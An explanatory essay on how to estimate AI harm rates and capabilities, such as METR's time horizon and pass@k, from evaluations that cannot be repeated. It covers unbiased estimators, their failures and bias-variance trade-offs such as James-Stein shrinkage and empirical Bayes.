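# How to estimate AI risk and capability from an evaluation that cannot be repeated

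## What a one-off evaluation measures and what cannot be repeated

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do or how it behaves. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic evaluate their frontier models (the most capable of their time) before release, and they let a few outside organisations do the same. The results help the company decide whether to release the model, and with what restrictions. Useful numbers for that decision include the chance that the model gives a harmful answer and the difficulty of the work it can finish unaided. Testers cannot observe such numbers directly, so they estimate them from a limited set of trials.

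Many of statisticians' standards for a good estimate describe how a method would perform on average if someone repeated the same study many times. These standards are poorly suited to pre-release evaluations because many of those are one-off evaluations, meaning that nobody will repeat the full procedure with the same model version, access, task set and testers, even if the testers repeat single runs within it.

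Testers work under tight practical limits. In July 2026, some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they now sometimes had days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often shared a single connection with other testers, and it capped the number of requests, so they could not run large tests in the time they had. Larger tests also need more computing power. Companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on the companies' good side, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios.

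METR (2026), a research non-profit, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model), a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw written-out reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve the published account. METR concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. It based this conclusion partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, because it did not consider its own measurement robust.

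### Estimand, estimator and estimate

Suppose a tester writes down a distribution of prompts, specifying which kinds of request users might send to a model and how often each kind would occur. She draws 300 prompts at random from it, sends each one once in a fresh conversation, and grades every answer as harmful or harmless by a written rule. None of the 300 answers is harmful. Assume that the draws are independent and that she makes no grading mistakes. The model has some fixed but unknown probability θ of answering harmfully when a prompt comes from this distribution. What does finding no harmful answers in 300 imply about θ, and how should a developer deciding whether to release the model act on it?

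The quantity that the evaluation is meant to measure, θ, is the *estimand*. An *estimator* is a rule that turns data into a number. One such rule is to take the share of harmful answers among the trials. Another is to add a few invented trials before taking the share, which has legitimate uses. The *estimate* is the number that a rule yields on the data at hand.

If the tester repeated the whole exercise many times with the same model, using 300 fresh prompts each time, the count of harmful answers would vary, and so would the estimate. The spread of these hypothetical estimates is the estimator's *sampling distribution*. It depends on the rule, the procedure and the true θ, and the tester sees only one draw from it.

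The estimand needs to be stated precisely. "The harm rate of the model" has no definite value until someone specifies the prompts, since schoolchildren with homework and people trying to extract weapon designs send very different ones. Even with a fixed set of questions, the estimand can be ambiguous. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance across the wider population of similar questions. The two can have the same point estimate but different uncertainty, because only the uncertainty in generalized accuracy includes the chance variation in which questions entered the test. NIST notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but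 not in generalized accuracy. In the 300-trial example, θ is like generalized accuracy in that it refers to the whole distribution of prompts, of which the 300 are a sample.

### The time horizon

The best-known example of a real measurement is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an AI agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

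The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For the rest, it relied on estimates. Critics dispute some of the lengths. An automatic scorer marks each attempt by the AI as a success or a failure.

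From these results METR fits a curve for each AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula. If p(t) is the probability of success on a task of length t, then

log( p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ) = α − β · log₂(t), with β > 0.

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. On the right, α reflects how capable the AI is overall, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. If β is large, the AI goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing over a narrow range of task lengths.

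At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so t = 2^((α − 1.39)/β). With the invented values α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, and t in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 13 minutes. On the same curve, the chance of success on a four-hour task is roughly 24%.

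Both horizons are calculated from the same two parameters, so better performance on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon, as one of the main contributors to the time horizon work points out in a piece for METR. More successes on very long tasks flatten the best-fitting curve, and a flatter curve can cross the 80% line at a shorter task length even though the AI is no worse at short tasks.

The time horizon also shows why it helps to distinguish the estimand from the estimator. Nguyen and Fithian define the estimand without a logistic curve. They let p(t) be the average success probability over tasks of length t, drawn from some distribution, and define the horizon as the t at which p(t) equals 50%. METR's logistic fit is one of several estimators of that horizon. Nguyen and Fithian tried others with more flexible curves and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AIs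 than 2-minute tasks. The estimates for six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes changed substantially, although the data were the same.

### What a tester can repeat

A sampling distribution is defined over imagined repetitions, so it depends on exactly what one imagines repeating. An evaluation has several layers, and what it means to repeat a layer differs a lot from one to another.

**Runs of the model on one task** are easy to repeat, and testers do repeat them. METR launches six independent runs per task, about 1,000 in all. In theory these take around a day, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and manual checks extend the process to at least one to two weeks.

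However, extra runs on the same task add less information than their number suggests. Once an AI has failed a task five times, for example, a sixth attempt adds little. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to 3 hours long, a range around its horizon. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all AIs in the data, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of runs on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed. The fitted curve would predict about 60% if runs were independent.

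**The choice of tasks** is a layer that testers could in principle repeat. In the 300-trial example, anyone can easily draw 300 new prompts from the written distribution, but repeating the choice for the time horizon is harder because people have to build each task and find out how long it takes. During an access window, testers only imagine or simulate the repetition. METR's error bars come from a bootstrap, which simulates new studies by resampling the existing task families, tasks and runs.

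The closest thing to a repetition came in January 2026, when METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributed such changes mainly to the new suite and to random noise between runs. But most of the old tasks stayed in, so the new suite was not an independent second sample. METR also thought it likely that the new tasks came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepted "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". To the extent that this is right, the two figures for GPT-5 estimate different quantities, and the gap between them is not purely sampling error. How much of the gap is sampling error is hard to say, because METR's author calls the distribution behind the suite "not super well-defined".

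**The choice of prompts and tools** includes the wording of the instructions and the choice of scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. Testers can vary both, and to some extent they do. For example, METR tries out scaffolds on a small development set before the main test. But few testers can rerun the whole evaluation under several set-ups in a short window.

The effect can be small or large. When METR ran its older tasks on two evaluation platforms, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on one and 6.0 on the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164 minutes. These differences include ordinary noise between runs. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a much larger difference in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities in a first test. With a new scaffold, it exploited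 71% at the first attempt and all of them given several attempts. They conclude that a capability test establishes only a lower bound.

Is it sensible, then, to think of the set-up as a random draw? Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, does so for test items and for prompt variants, among which he counts scaffolds. He treats the model as fixed, because testers pick it on purpose. If one leaves out the interactions between layers, the variance of an average score in his framework is

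σ²(items)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(runs)/(N·V·R)

for N items, V prompt variants and R runs of each combination. With a single prompt variant V equals 1, and the middle term keeps its full size however many items and runs the tester adds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) likewise treats both scaffolds and benchmarks as random draws, in a comparison of five models on four of each. Its generalizability coefficient, which would be near 1 if the differences between models held up under other scaffolds and benchmarks, came out at 0.251. The uncertainty ran from 0 to 0.879, so five models settle very little on this point.

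Paraphrases of a prompt seem to fit the random-draw picture better than scaffolds do. A tester who wants to know what a model can do looks for the scaffold it performs best with, and the best of several candidates is not a typical member of any population.

**The model version and the access window** are the layer an outside tester normally cannot repeat at all. This can be a problem even for models that were once public. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 earlier models on its new suite, in part because some were no longer available.

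Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a clear example. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version during a limited window in March 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR added the result to its public chart on May 8, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes the early version, an internal checkpoint, from a much stronger April version, which Anthropic released to the participants in its Project Glasswing.

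If METR had returned in April with the same tasks and scaffold, it would have measured a different model, and so a different estimand. Anthropic may still have the March checkpoint, so a second round on it is perhaps possible in principle. But the testers would now know that model's quirks, and the result would come too late for the decisions the first round was meant to inform.

The March figure has no single sampling distribution until we specify which layers vary. If only the runs vary, the hypothetical estimates lie fairly close together. If the tasks vary too, the estimates spread further. If the scaffold varies, it is unclear what population to draw it from. The 300-trial example avoids these problems because it is constructed so that only the prompts and the model's answers vary, which makes it a good place to try each criterion before applying it to the time horizon. In both cases,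 however, the tester has a single draw, and nobody will ever see the others. This leaves open how a criterion that describes an estimator's average behaviour over repetitions applies to the one estimate in hand.

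## Unbiased estimators and what they promise for a single estimate

Unbiasedness is a condition on the average of the sampling distribution. Write δ(X) for the number that an estimator yields on the data X. The estimator is *unbiased* if

E_θ[δ(X)] = θ for every possible θ,

where E_θ stands for the average over imagined repetitions when the true value is θ. The left side minus the right side is the *bias*.

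Unbiasedness requires zero bias for every possible θ, which excludes estimators that give the same answer whatever the data. GULP's *Why Unbiasedness?* (2015), a set of lecture notes, describes a man who knows no statistics and always answers 5. If the true value is 5, his error is zero. No estimator that relies on data can have the smallest error at every true value, because at each value, someone who always guesses that value does better. Once these guessers are excluded, statisticians can look for the best estimator among those that remain.

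In the 300-trial example, let X be the number of harmful answers. Its average over repetitions is 300θ, so X/300 is an unbiased estimate of θ. If there are no harmful answers, the estimate is zero. Every other unbiased rule must also give zero for this result. If the model never answered harmfully, θ would be 0 and every repetition would produce zero harmful answers. The average estimate would then be whatever the rule gives for that result, and unbiasedness requires this average to be 0. A tester who sees no harmful answers must therefore report zero if she wants an unbiased estimate, even if she doesn't believe the harm rate is exactly zero.

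Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 1,000 and each evaluation samples 300 answers. About 74% of evaluations would contain no harmful answers and give an estimate of zero. Another 22% would contain one and give an estimate of 1 in 300, more than three times the true rate, and the remaining 4% would give higher estimates. The estimator is unbiased because these estimates average exactly 1 in 1,000, although no single evaluation can give that figure. The estimate is too low about three times out of four, so "unbiased" does not mean, as people sometimes assume, that an estimate is too high as often as it is too low.

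Unbiasedness is attractive partly because errors cancel when many results are averaged. If 100 testers ran this evaluation independently and averaged their estimates, the result would typically lie within about 0.02 percentage points of the true 0.1%. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* analyses an alternative rule that adds one invented harmful answer and one invented harmless answer before taking the share of harmful answers. With no harmful answers in 300 trials, this rule gives 1/302, or 0.33%. When the truth is 0.1%, its estimates average 0.43% over repetitions, and averaging more of them does not bring the result closer to the truth.

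Unbiasedness is also attractive because it keeps the tester's opinions out of the estimate. Once she fixes the number of trials at 300, X/300 is the only unbiased rule, so two testers who disagree about the model must still report the same estimate from the same results. A tester who instead adds invented trials has to judge how many to add.

### The chance of success in several attempts

A programmer can ask a model for five solutions and keep one that works, and someone trying to extract dangerous instructions can also ask five times. Evaluators measure success in such cases with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

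Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated pass@k for OpenAI's Codex on 164 programming problems. The direct method is to make k attempts at each problem and record whether any passes the tests. This is unbiased but noisy, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead made n = 200 attempts per problem and used all of them for every k up to 100.

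Their estimator works as follows. Suppose c of the n attempts succeed, and pick k of the n at random without putting any back. There are C(n,k) possible picks, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these, C(n−c,k) contain only failures. The share of picks with at least one success is therefore

1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k).

This estimator is unbiased because each pick consists of k independent attempts, so before the results are known, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The estimator averages over all the picks, so it has the same expected value as each one. Chen and colleagues prove this with algebra. Because C(n−c,k)·C(n,c)/C(n,k) = C(n−k,c), the expected share of all-failure picks is (1 − p)^k times a sum of binomial probabilities for n − k trials, which add up to 1.

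Take n = 10 attempts with c = 1 success, and k = 5. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts from ten, and 126 of them miss the success, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 0.50. A tester might instead put the observed success rate of 0.1 into the formula for pass@k. This *plug-in* estimate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. It is equivalent to drawing five of the ten attempts with replacement, so the same failure can come up twice, and five draws cover on average only 4.1 different attempts.

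Which of the two estimates is closer to the truth depends on p. If p is 0.1, the true pass@5 is 0.41, so the plug-in estimate is exactly right on these data and the unbiased estimate is 0.09 too high. If p is 0.13, the true pass@5 is 0.50 and the unbiased estimate is the accurate one. With p = 0.1, about 35% of repetitions would contain no success, and both estimators would then give zero. To average 0.41 over all repetitions, the unbiased estimator must therefore give values that are too high in some other repetitions, including those with a single success. The plug-in estimator averages 0.35.

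Chen and colleagues wanted an unbiased estimator so that they could compare models fairly. The plug-in estimate is too low on average by an amount that depends on n. With p = 0.1 and k = 5, its average rises from 0.35 for ten attempts to 0.406 for 200, so a model can seem better merely because testers sampled more from it. Testers do vary n. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of StarCoder, a code-writing model, made 200 attempts with open models and 20 with models they reached through a company's interface. It also notes that most developers report only pass@1. The plug-in and unbiased estimates are equal when k = 1, so the concern applies only to larger k.

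The pass@k estimator remains standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches it and notes that one batch of 200 attempts is enough to estimate pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. Chen and colleagues show that the direct method's fault is high variance, not bias as the guide claims. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with Bayesian estimates, partly because pass@k is very noisy when k is close to n, the number of attempts.

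### Quantities that have no unbiased estimator

Chen and colleagues' formula needs at least k attempts. This is no accident of their method, because no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists with fewer. For n independent trials, the average of any estimator δ is

δ(0)·(1 − p)ⁿ + δ(1)·n·p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + δ(n)·pⁿ.

Whatever numbers the tester chooses for δ(0), δ(1) and so on, this sum is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. If the quantity she wants to estimate is not such a polynomial, the sum cannot equal it for every p, so it has no unbiased estimator. Every polynomial of degree n or less equals the sum for exactly one choice of these numbers, so it has exactly one unbiased estimator. X/300 is therefore the only unbiased estimator of p.

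The chance of at least one harmful answer in k uses is a polynomial of degree k in the chance of a harmful answer in a single use. From 300 trials, a tester can estimate it without bias for up to 300 uses, though all of these estimates are zero if no trial produces a harmful answer. No unbiased estimator exists for more than 300 uses, and developers have to forecast at a scale closer to a million. Statisticians call the smallest number of observations that allows an unbiased estimate of a quantity its *degree*. *Unbiased Estimation in Convex Families* (Bickel and Lehmann, 1969) works out the degree for harder cases, such as the distance between two samples.

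Some quantities have no unbiased estimator based on a fixed number of trials. One is 1/p, the average number of uses up to and including the first harmful answer. The expected value of any estimator based on a fixed number of trials is a polynomial in p, and 1/p is not a polynomial. But if the tester keeps going until the first harmful answer appears, the number of trials she needed is an unbiased estimate of 1/p. Whether an unbiased estimator exists therefore depends on how the trials are run as well as on the quantity being estimated.

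A similar argument applies to METR's time horizon. A fixed set of tasks and a fixed number of runs can produce only finitely many tables of successes and failures, so any estimator has a largest possible estimate. Its average cannot exceed that maximum, but an AI's true horizon can be arbitrarily long, so no estimator can be unbiased for every possible AI. In practice the problem is most serious for models that are too capable for the tasks to measure well, as Claude Mythos Preview was.

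### Forecasting two months without an incident

Even when an unbiased estimator exists, it can be useless. Suppose a developer gives a small group of users access to a model for a trial month and counts X incidents. Incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ per month, so X has a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of x incidents is e^(−λ)λˣ/x!. The developer wants to use X to estimate the chance of two further months without an incident, which is e^(−2λ) if the rate stays the same.

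This is a classic counterexample, which Hardy, in *An Illuminating Counterexample*, sets out in abstract form. An unbiased estimator δ must satisfy

Σ δ(x)·e^(−λ)λˣ/x! = e^(−2λ) for every λ,

where the sum runs over x = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Multiplying both sides by e^λ leaves

Σ δ(x)·λˣ/x! = e^(−λ).

The right side has the power series Σ (−1)ˣ·λˣ/x!. Two power series can agree for every λ only if all their coefficients match, so δ(x) = (−1)ˣ. The only unbiased estimator equals +1 if the number of incidents is even and −1 if it is odd.

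After 200 incidents in the trial month, the developer would have to put the chance of two quiet months at 100%. After three incidents she would have to put it at −100%, which is not a probability. Yet the average estimate over repetitions equals the true chance. If λ = 0.5, X is even in 68.4% of repetitions and odd in 31.6%, and the difference is 0.368, which is e^(−1). *Maximum likelihood estimators uniformly minimize distribution variance among distribution unbiased estimators* (2015) recounts a version for three further months, by the statistician Erich Lehmann, in which the only unbiased estimate is (−2)ˣ. After ten incidents, the estimated probability would be 1,024.

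The trouble comes from forecasting further ahead than the test lasted. For a trial of T months with X incidents and a forecast of m months, the same derivation gives (1 − m/T)^X. A four-month trial and a two-month forecast give (1/2)^X, which falls sensibly from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 as incidents accumulate. When m equals T, the estimate is 1 after no incidents and 0 after any. *Pathologies of Orthodox Statistics* (Minka, 2001) derives this case and finds it no more reasonable. Once m exceeds T, the expression in brackets is negative, so the estimate changes sign with each additional incident. Pre-release tests are usually much shorter than the deployments that follow them.

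Hardy considers e^(−2X) a far better estimator. This plug-in rule treats the observed count as the rate. It is heavily biased, averaging 0.65 at λ = 0.5 when the true value is 0.37, but its estimates always lie between 0 and 1 and are close to zero after many incidents. Like the unbiased rule, though, it wrongly puts the chance of two more quiet months at 100% after a month with no incidents.

### Hours or log hours

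The plug-in rule is biased even though X is an unbiased estimate of λ. An unbiased estimate generally becomes biased when converted to another scale, unless the conversion is linear, such as from hours to minutes.

An estimator of an AI's time horizon can be unbiased on one scale and biased on another. Suppose the true horizon is 4 hours and an evaluation is equally likely to estimate it at 2 hours or 8. On a scale of doublings (logarithms to base 2), the truth is 2 and the estimates are 1 and 3, so the average is right. In hours, the estimates average 5, which is 25% too high. An estimator with the right average in hours would be too low on average in doublings, unless it never varied. METR's curve uses log time, but METR reports horizons in minutes and hours. It is hard to argue that errors should average out on one scale rather than the other.

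A tester with unbiased estimates in log hours generally cannot convert them into sensible unbiased estimates in hours. *On nonnegative unbiased estimators* (2013) proves that someone who has only a supply of unbiased estimates of λ, and knows nothing else about them, cannot turn them into an estimate of e^λ that is both unbiased and never negative.

*Median-unbiasedness* solves part of this problem. An estimator is median-unbiased if the median of its sampling distribution, rather than the mean, equals the true value, so it is too high as often as too low. In the example above, half of the estimates lie below 4 hours and half lie above, and this stays true on any scale that keeps the order of the numbers. A tester can therefore convert a median-unbiased estimate from log hours to hours without losing the property.

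The repair is partial, because median-unbiased estimates do not generally average out to the truth, and the property does not limit the size of the errors. With counts, it may also be impossible to achieve exactly. If θ is between 0 and 0.23%, more than half of all 300-trial evaluations produce no harmful answers, so the median estimate is whatever the rule gives for zero harmful answers, and that one number cannot equal every θ in the range. A tester can come close by reporting the θ at which a result as low as hers would occur half the time. For no harmful answers, she solves (1 − θ)³⁰⁰ = 0.5 and gets 0.23%. Over repeated evaluations, this rule gives an estimate that is too low less than half the time, whatever θ is. Many readers may find 0.23% more useful than zero.

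### Whether the average matters to a single user

The physicist E. T. Jaynes objected to judging an estimate by imagined repetitions. He argued in *Probability Theory as Logic* that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases. A developer has one data set and wants to know what it implies about one model. The statistician L. J. Savage also rejected unbiasedness as a goal. *The 'unbiased-estimator' fallacy* points out that the definition allows an unbiased estimate to be arbitrarily far from the truth on the data set at hand.

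The averages also depend on what the tester would have done if the data had been different. Suppose she sees three harmful answers in 300 trials, the third of them on the last trial. If she had planned to run 300 trials, the unbiased estimate is 3/300, or 1%. If she had planned to continue until the third harmful answer, Minka shows that it is (3 − 1)/(300 − 1), or 0.67%. The estimates differ even though the model gave the same answers in the same order. If she had planned to stop at the first harmful answer and found it on trial 300, the unbiased estimate would be zero, even though the model had just given a harmful answer.

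According to Minka, Jaynes explained the problem by pointing out that the data contain both the number of trials and the number of harmful answers, so it should not matter which of them the tester fixed beforehand. The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* describes such dependence on the stopping plan as a violation of the likelihood principle, under which the same observations should lead to the same conclusions. Stopping plans do affect how often a procedure misleads people, as supporters of long-run averages can reply, but in a short access window a tester may have no definite plan. It may be unclear whether she would have stopped early after a serious incident, or whether the company would have given her more time.

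The statistician Andrew Gelman has a narrower objection. He argues on his blog that bias matters, but only for reasonable values of the unknown quantity. Classical unbiasedness requires the average to be correct at every value, however implausible, and an estimator has to be a "contortionist" to achieve this. (He treats unbiased prediction as a separate idea.) The incident example fits his description. The estimate swings between +1 and −1 because its average has to be right even for hundreds of incidents a month, a rate that no developer would consider possible after a quiet trial. The zero in the 300-trial example also fits, since the argument for it relied on the case where θ is exactly zero.

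One reply to these critics is that the results of one-time evaluations are usually combined with others. A government institute may average harm rates over many models, and forecasters fit trends through the time horizons of successive releases. Even if θ differs from model to model, the average of unbiased estimates is an unbiased estimate of the average θ. A small bias that hardly matters in one report can become the main source of error in the average if the reports share it, because averaging more reports reduces only the random error.

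This pooling defence is a good one for people who combine results, but it has limits. The errors cancel only if they are independent, and a faulty grader that every tester uses will distort the average as much as it distorts each report. If each report gives the number of harmful answers and the number of trials, the person pooling them can also add up the counts and ignore the testers' own estimates. Nor does the cancellation help a developer who must decide about one particular model, because an estimate for that model that was far too low in March is still harmful even if a different model's estimate was too high in June.

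Another reply is that if a tester keeps his own beliefs out of an unbiased report, a reader can combine it with her *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what she believed about θ before seeing the data. If the tester has already moved his estimate toward what he expected, she cannot easily undo this. If they both relied on the same earlier models, she will then count the evidence from those models twice.

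This seems right, but it supports publishing the data more than it supports unbiasedness. An estimate of zero could come from three trials or from 300, and a reader needs to know which before she can combine it with other estimates. In the incident example, the unbiased estimate is the less informative one. From "+1" she learns only that the number of incidents was even, whereas she can recover X exactly from the biased estimate e^(−2X). She can likewise work back from 1/302 to zero harmful answers if the tester states the rule and the number of trials. She cannot undo an adjustment that the tester made by unstated judgement.

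A commenter on Gelman's post offers a different defence. He argues that the main advantage of a randomised trial is that people know the bias is zero, and that a design with a bias guaranteed to be below some known limit would have most of the same advantages. If prompts are drawn at random from a written distribution, the tester knows that X/300 has zero bias. The tester also knows a limit for the rule with two invented answers, because its bias is (1 − 2θ)/302, which never exceeds a third of a percentage point in either direction. Whether that is small depends on the harm, and for a harm rate near 1 in 1,000, the bias is more than three times the rate itself.

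## Accepting bias to reduce error

An estimator can be right on average and still be far from the truth in most repetitions, because its estimates vary so much. *Mean squared error* takes both bias and variation into account. It is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth over imagined repetitions, E_θ[(δ(X) − θ)²]. To see what it consists of, write m for the estimator's average, E_θ[δ(X)], and split the error of each estimate into two parts:

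δ(X) − θ = (δ(X) − m) + (m − θ).

Here δ(X) − m is the distance of this estimate from the estimator's own average, and m − θ is the bias, which is the same in every repetition. Squaring the sum gives both squares plus twice the product. Since δ(X) − m averages zero over repetitions, so does the product, and what remains is

mean squared error = variance + bias².

An unbiased estimator's mean squared error equals its variance. A biased estimator has a lower mean squared error if it reduces the variance by more than the square of its bias.

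Whether accepting bias reduces error depends on where the bias pulls the estimate. Suppose the true harm rate in the 300-trial example is 0.1%. The typical error of X/300 (the square root of its mean squared error) is then 0.18 percentage points. The rule that adds one invented harmful answer and one invented harmless one has a typical error of 0.38 points, about twice as much, because it pulls the estimate toward 50%, a strange value to expect for a harm rate. This rule beats X/300 only if the true rate is between about 15% and 85%.

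Suppose the tester knows that earlier models answered harmfully about once in 500 prompts, so she adds 500 invented trials with one harmful answer to her 300 real trials. If she sees no harmful answers in the real trials, her estimate is 1/800, or 0.125%. When the true rate is 0.1%, this method has a typical error of 0.09 percentage points, half that of X/300. It is more accurate than X/300 for true rates between about 0.04% and 1.1%. But if the new model is much worse than its predecessors, with a true rate of 2%, the typical error is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for X/300.

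### Admissible estimators

None of these three rules is best for every true rate. But some estimators are *inadmissible*, meaning that another estimator is at least as good at every possible true value and better at some. All other estimators are *admissible*.

Admissibility is only a weak reason to use a rule. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson point out in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that even a rule that ignores the data, such as always answering 5, is admissible. Learning that a rule is inadmissible is more informative, because it gives a tester who cares about squared error a reason to switch to another rule.

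According to Vassend and colleagues, Spanos would rule out any biased estimator because estimation aims to pinpoint the true value. They reply that no estimator is likely to do that from finite data, so it is reasonable to prefer the one with the lower expected error. This reply seems right for one-off evaluations, where nobody will collect the further data that would let an estimate converge on the truth.

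### Three or more means

If measurement errors are normal, a single measurement is an admissible estimate of a single mean. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that estimating each mean by its own measurement is inadmissible when there are three or more means and the aim is to minimise the total squared error.

Take k independent measurements X₁, …, X_k, each with normal errors of variance 1, of true means θ₁, …, θ_k. Before seeing the data, choose any guesses μ₁, …, μ_k. The James-Stein estimator of the i-th mean is

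δᵢ = μᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)/S)·(Xᵢ − μᵢ), where S = Σ(Xⱼ − μⱼ)².

It moves every measurement toward its guess by the same proportion, and it moves them further when the measurements as a whole lie close to the guesses. (If (k − 2)/S exceeds 1, the formula overshoots the guess, and simply stopping at the guess gives a smaller error.) Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give a bound for its total mean squared error:

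k − (k − 2)² / (k − 2 + Σ(θⱼ − μⱼ)²).

This is less than k, the total for the raw measurements, however poor the guesses are. With ten means and perfect guesses, the total is 2 instead of 10. The gain shrinks as the guesses get worse, and if each true mean is two standard errors from its guess, the total is about 8.7.

The estimator works because noise tends to push the measurements further from the guesses than the true means are. On average, S exceeds the corresponding sum for the true means by k, and shrinking the measurements toward the guesses corrects for this. With only one or two means, the reduction in variance is too small to make up for the added bias for some true values.

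Stein's result applies to the total error, not to the error for each mean. According to Efron and Morris, the mean squared error for a single mean can be as much as k/4 times that of the raw measurement. They used the first 45 at-bats of 18 baseball players in 1970 to predict each player's batting average (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. They shrank the estimates toward the group average, which requires at least four means. The total squared error, on a transformed scale, fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players. One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, who hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats and .346 over the rest of the season, while his shrunken estimate was .290.

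Shrinking reduces the expected total error even when the means are unrelated. Vassend and colleagues retell an example in which a statistician adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the baseball data. But suppose 40% of the sampled cars are foreign and the overall average is about 27%. Shrinking lowers the estimated share of foreign cars to below 40%. If the statistician had recorded domestic cars instead, shrinking would have lowered their estimated share to below 60%, which contradicts the first estimate because the two shares must add up to 100%.

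Vassend and colleagues conclude that people should shrink their estimates if they want the lowest total error over several problems, but not if they care about each problem for its own sake. A developer who has to decide about one model cares about that one problem, so Stein's theorem gives her no reason to shrink. To justify shrinking, she needs some evidence that the value she shrinks toward is close to the truth for this model.

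### One model among comparable models

Results from similar models can provide such evidence. Suppose a model passes 14 of 20 tasks, comparable models pass 50% on average, and their true pass rates have a variance of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The tester reports a weighted average w·X + (1 − w)·M, where X is the model's own pass rate and M is the average of the group. If A is the variance between models and D is the sampling variance of X, the mean squared error over models of this kind is

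w²·D + (1 − w)²·A,

which is smallest when w = A/(A + D).

Here D is about 0.7 × 0.3/20 = 0.0105, so w is 0.01/0.0205, or 0.49. The estimate moves from 70% to about 60%. The typical error is 10 points for both the model's own pass rate and the group average, and 7 points for the combination. To get the same improvement from testing alone, she would need about 41 tasks instead of 20.

These errors are averages over comparable models, and the error for an individual model can be larger. In the extreme case, the tester ignores the model's own result and reports only the centre. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) states that this helps exactly when the squared distance from the true pass rate to the centre is less than the sampling variance. In the example, that means a true pass rate within about 10 points of 50%. Moving the estimate only about halfway to the centre is safer. With w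 = 0.49, shrinking helps if the true rate is between about 33% and 67%, which would cover roughly 92% of comparable models if their pass rates follow a normal distribution. For a model with a true rate of 80%, the shrunken estimate averages 65% and has a typical error of 16 points, compared with 9 for the raw pass rate.

The tester rarely knows M and A in advance. In *empirical Bayes* methods, she estimates them from the results of the whole group. For example, she can estimate A by subtracting the variance due to sampling from the observed variance of the pass rates. The James-Stein estimator is a special case in which (k − 2)/S estimates D/(A + D). With only four or five comparable models, A is very uncertain, and so is the right amount of shrinkage.

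### Tests with few questions per topic

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested empirical Bayes on benchmarks with many questions overall but few on each topic. It compared three estimates of a model's accuracy on each topic. The direct estimate was the share of correct answers on that topic. The regression estimate predicted accuracy from results on other topics, using features such as the question text and the model's stated confidence. The empirical Bayes estimate combined these two with weights like those above.

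The experiment used four small language models and twelve multiple-choice datasets, with samples of about ten questions for some topics. It drew 1,000 samples from each dataset and measured error against accuracy on the full dataset. The mean squared error of empirical Bayes was on average 30% lower than that of the direct estimate and 20% lower than that of the regression. A 30% reduction in mean squared error reduces the typical error, which is its square root, by about 16%.

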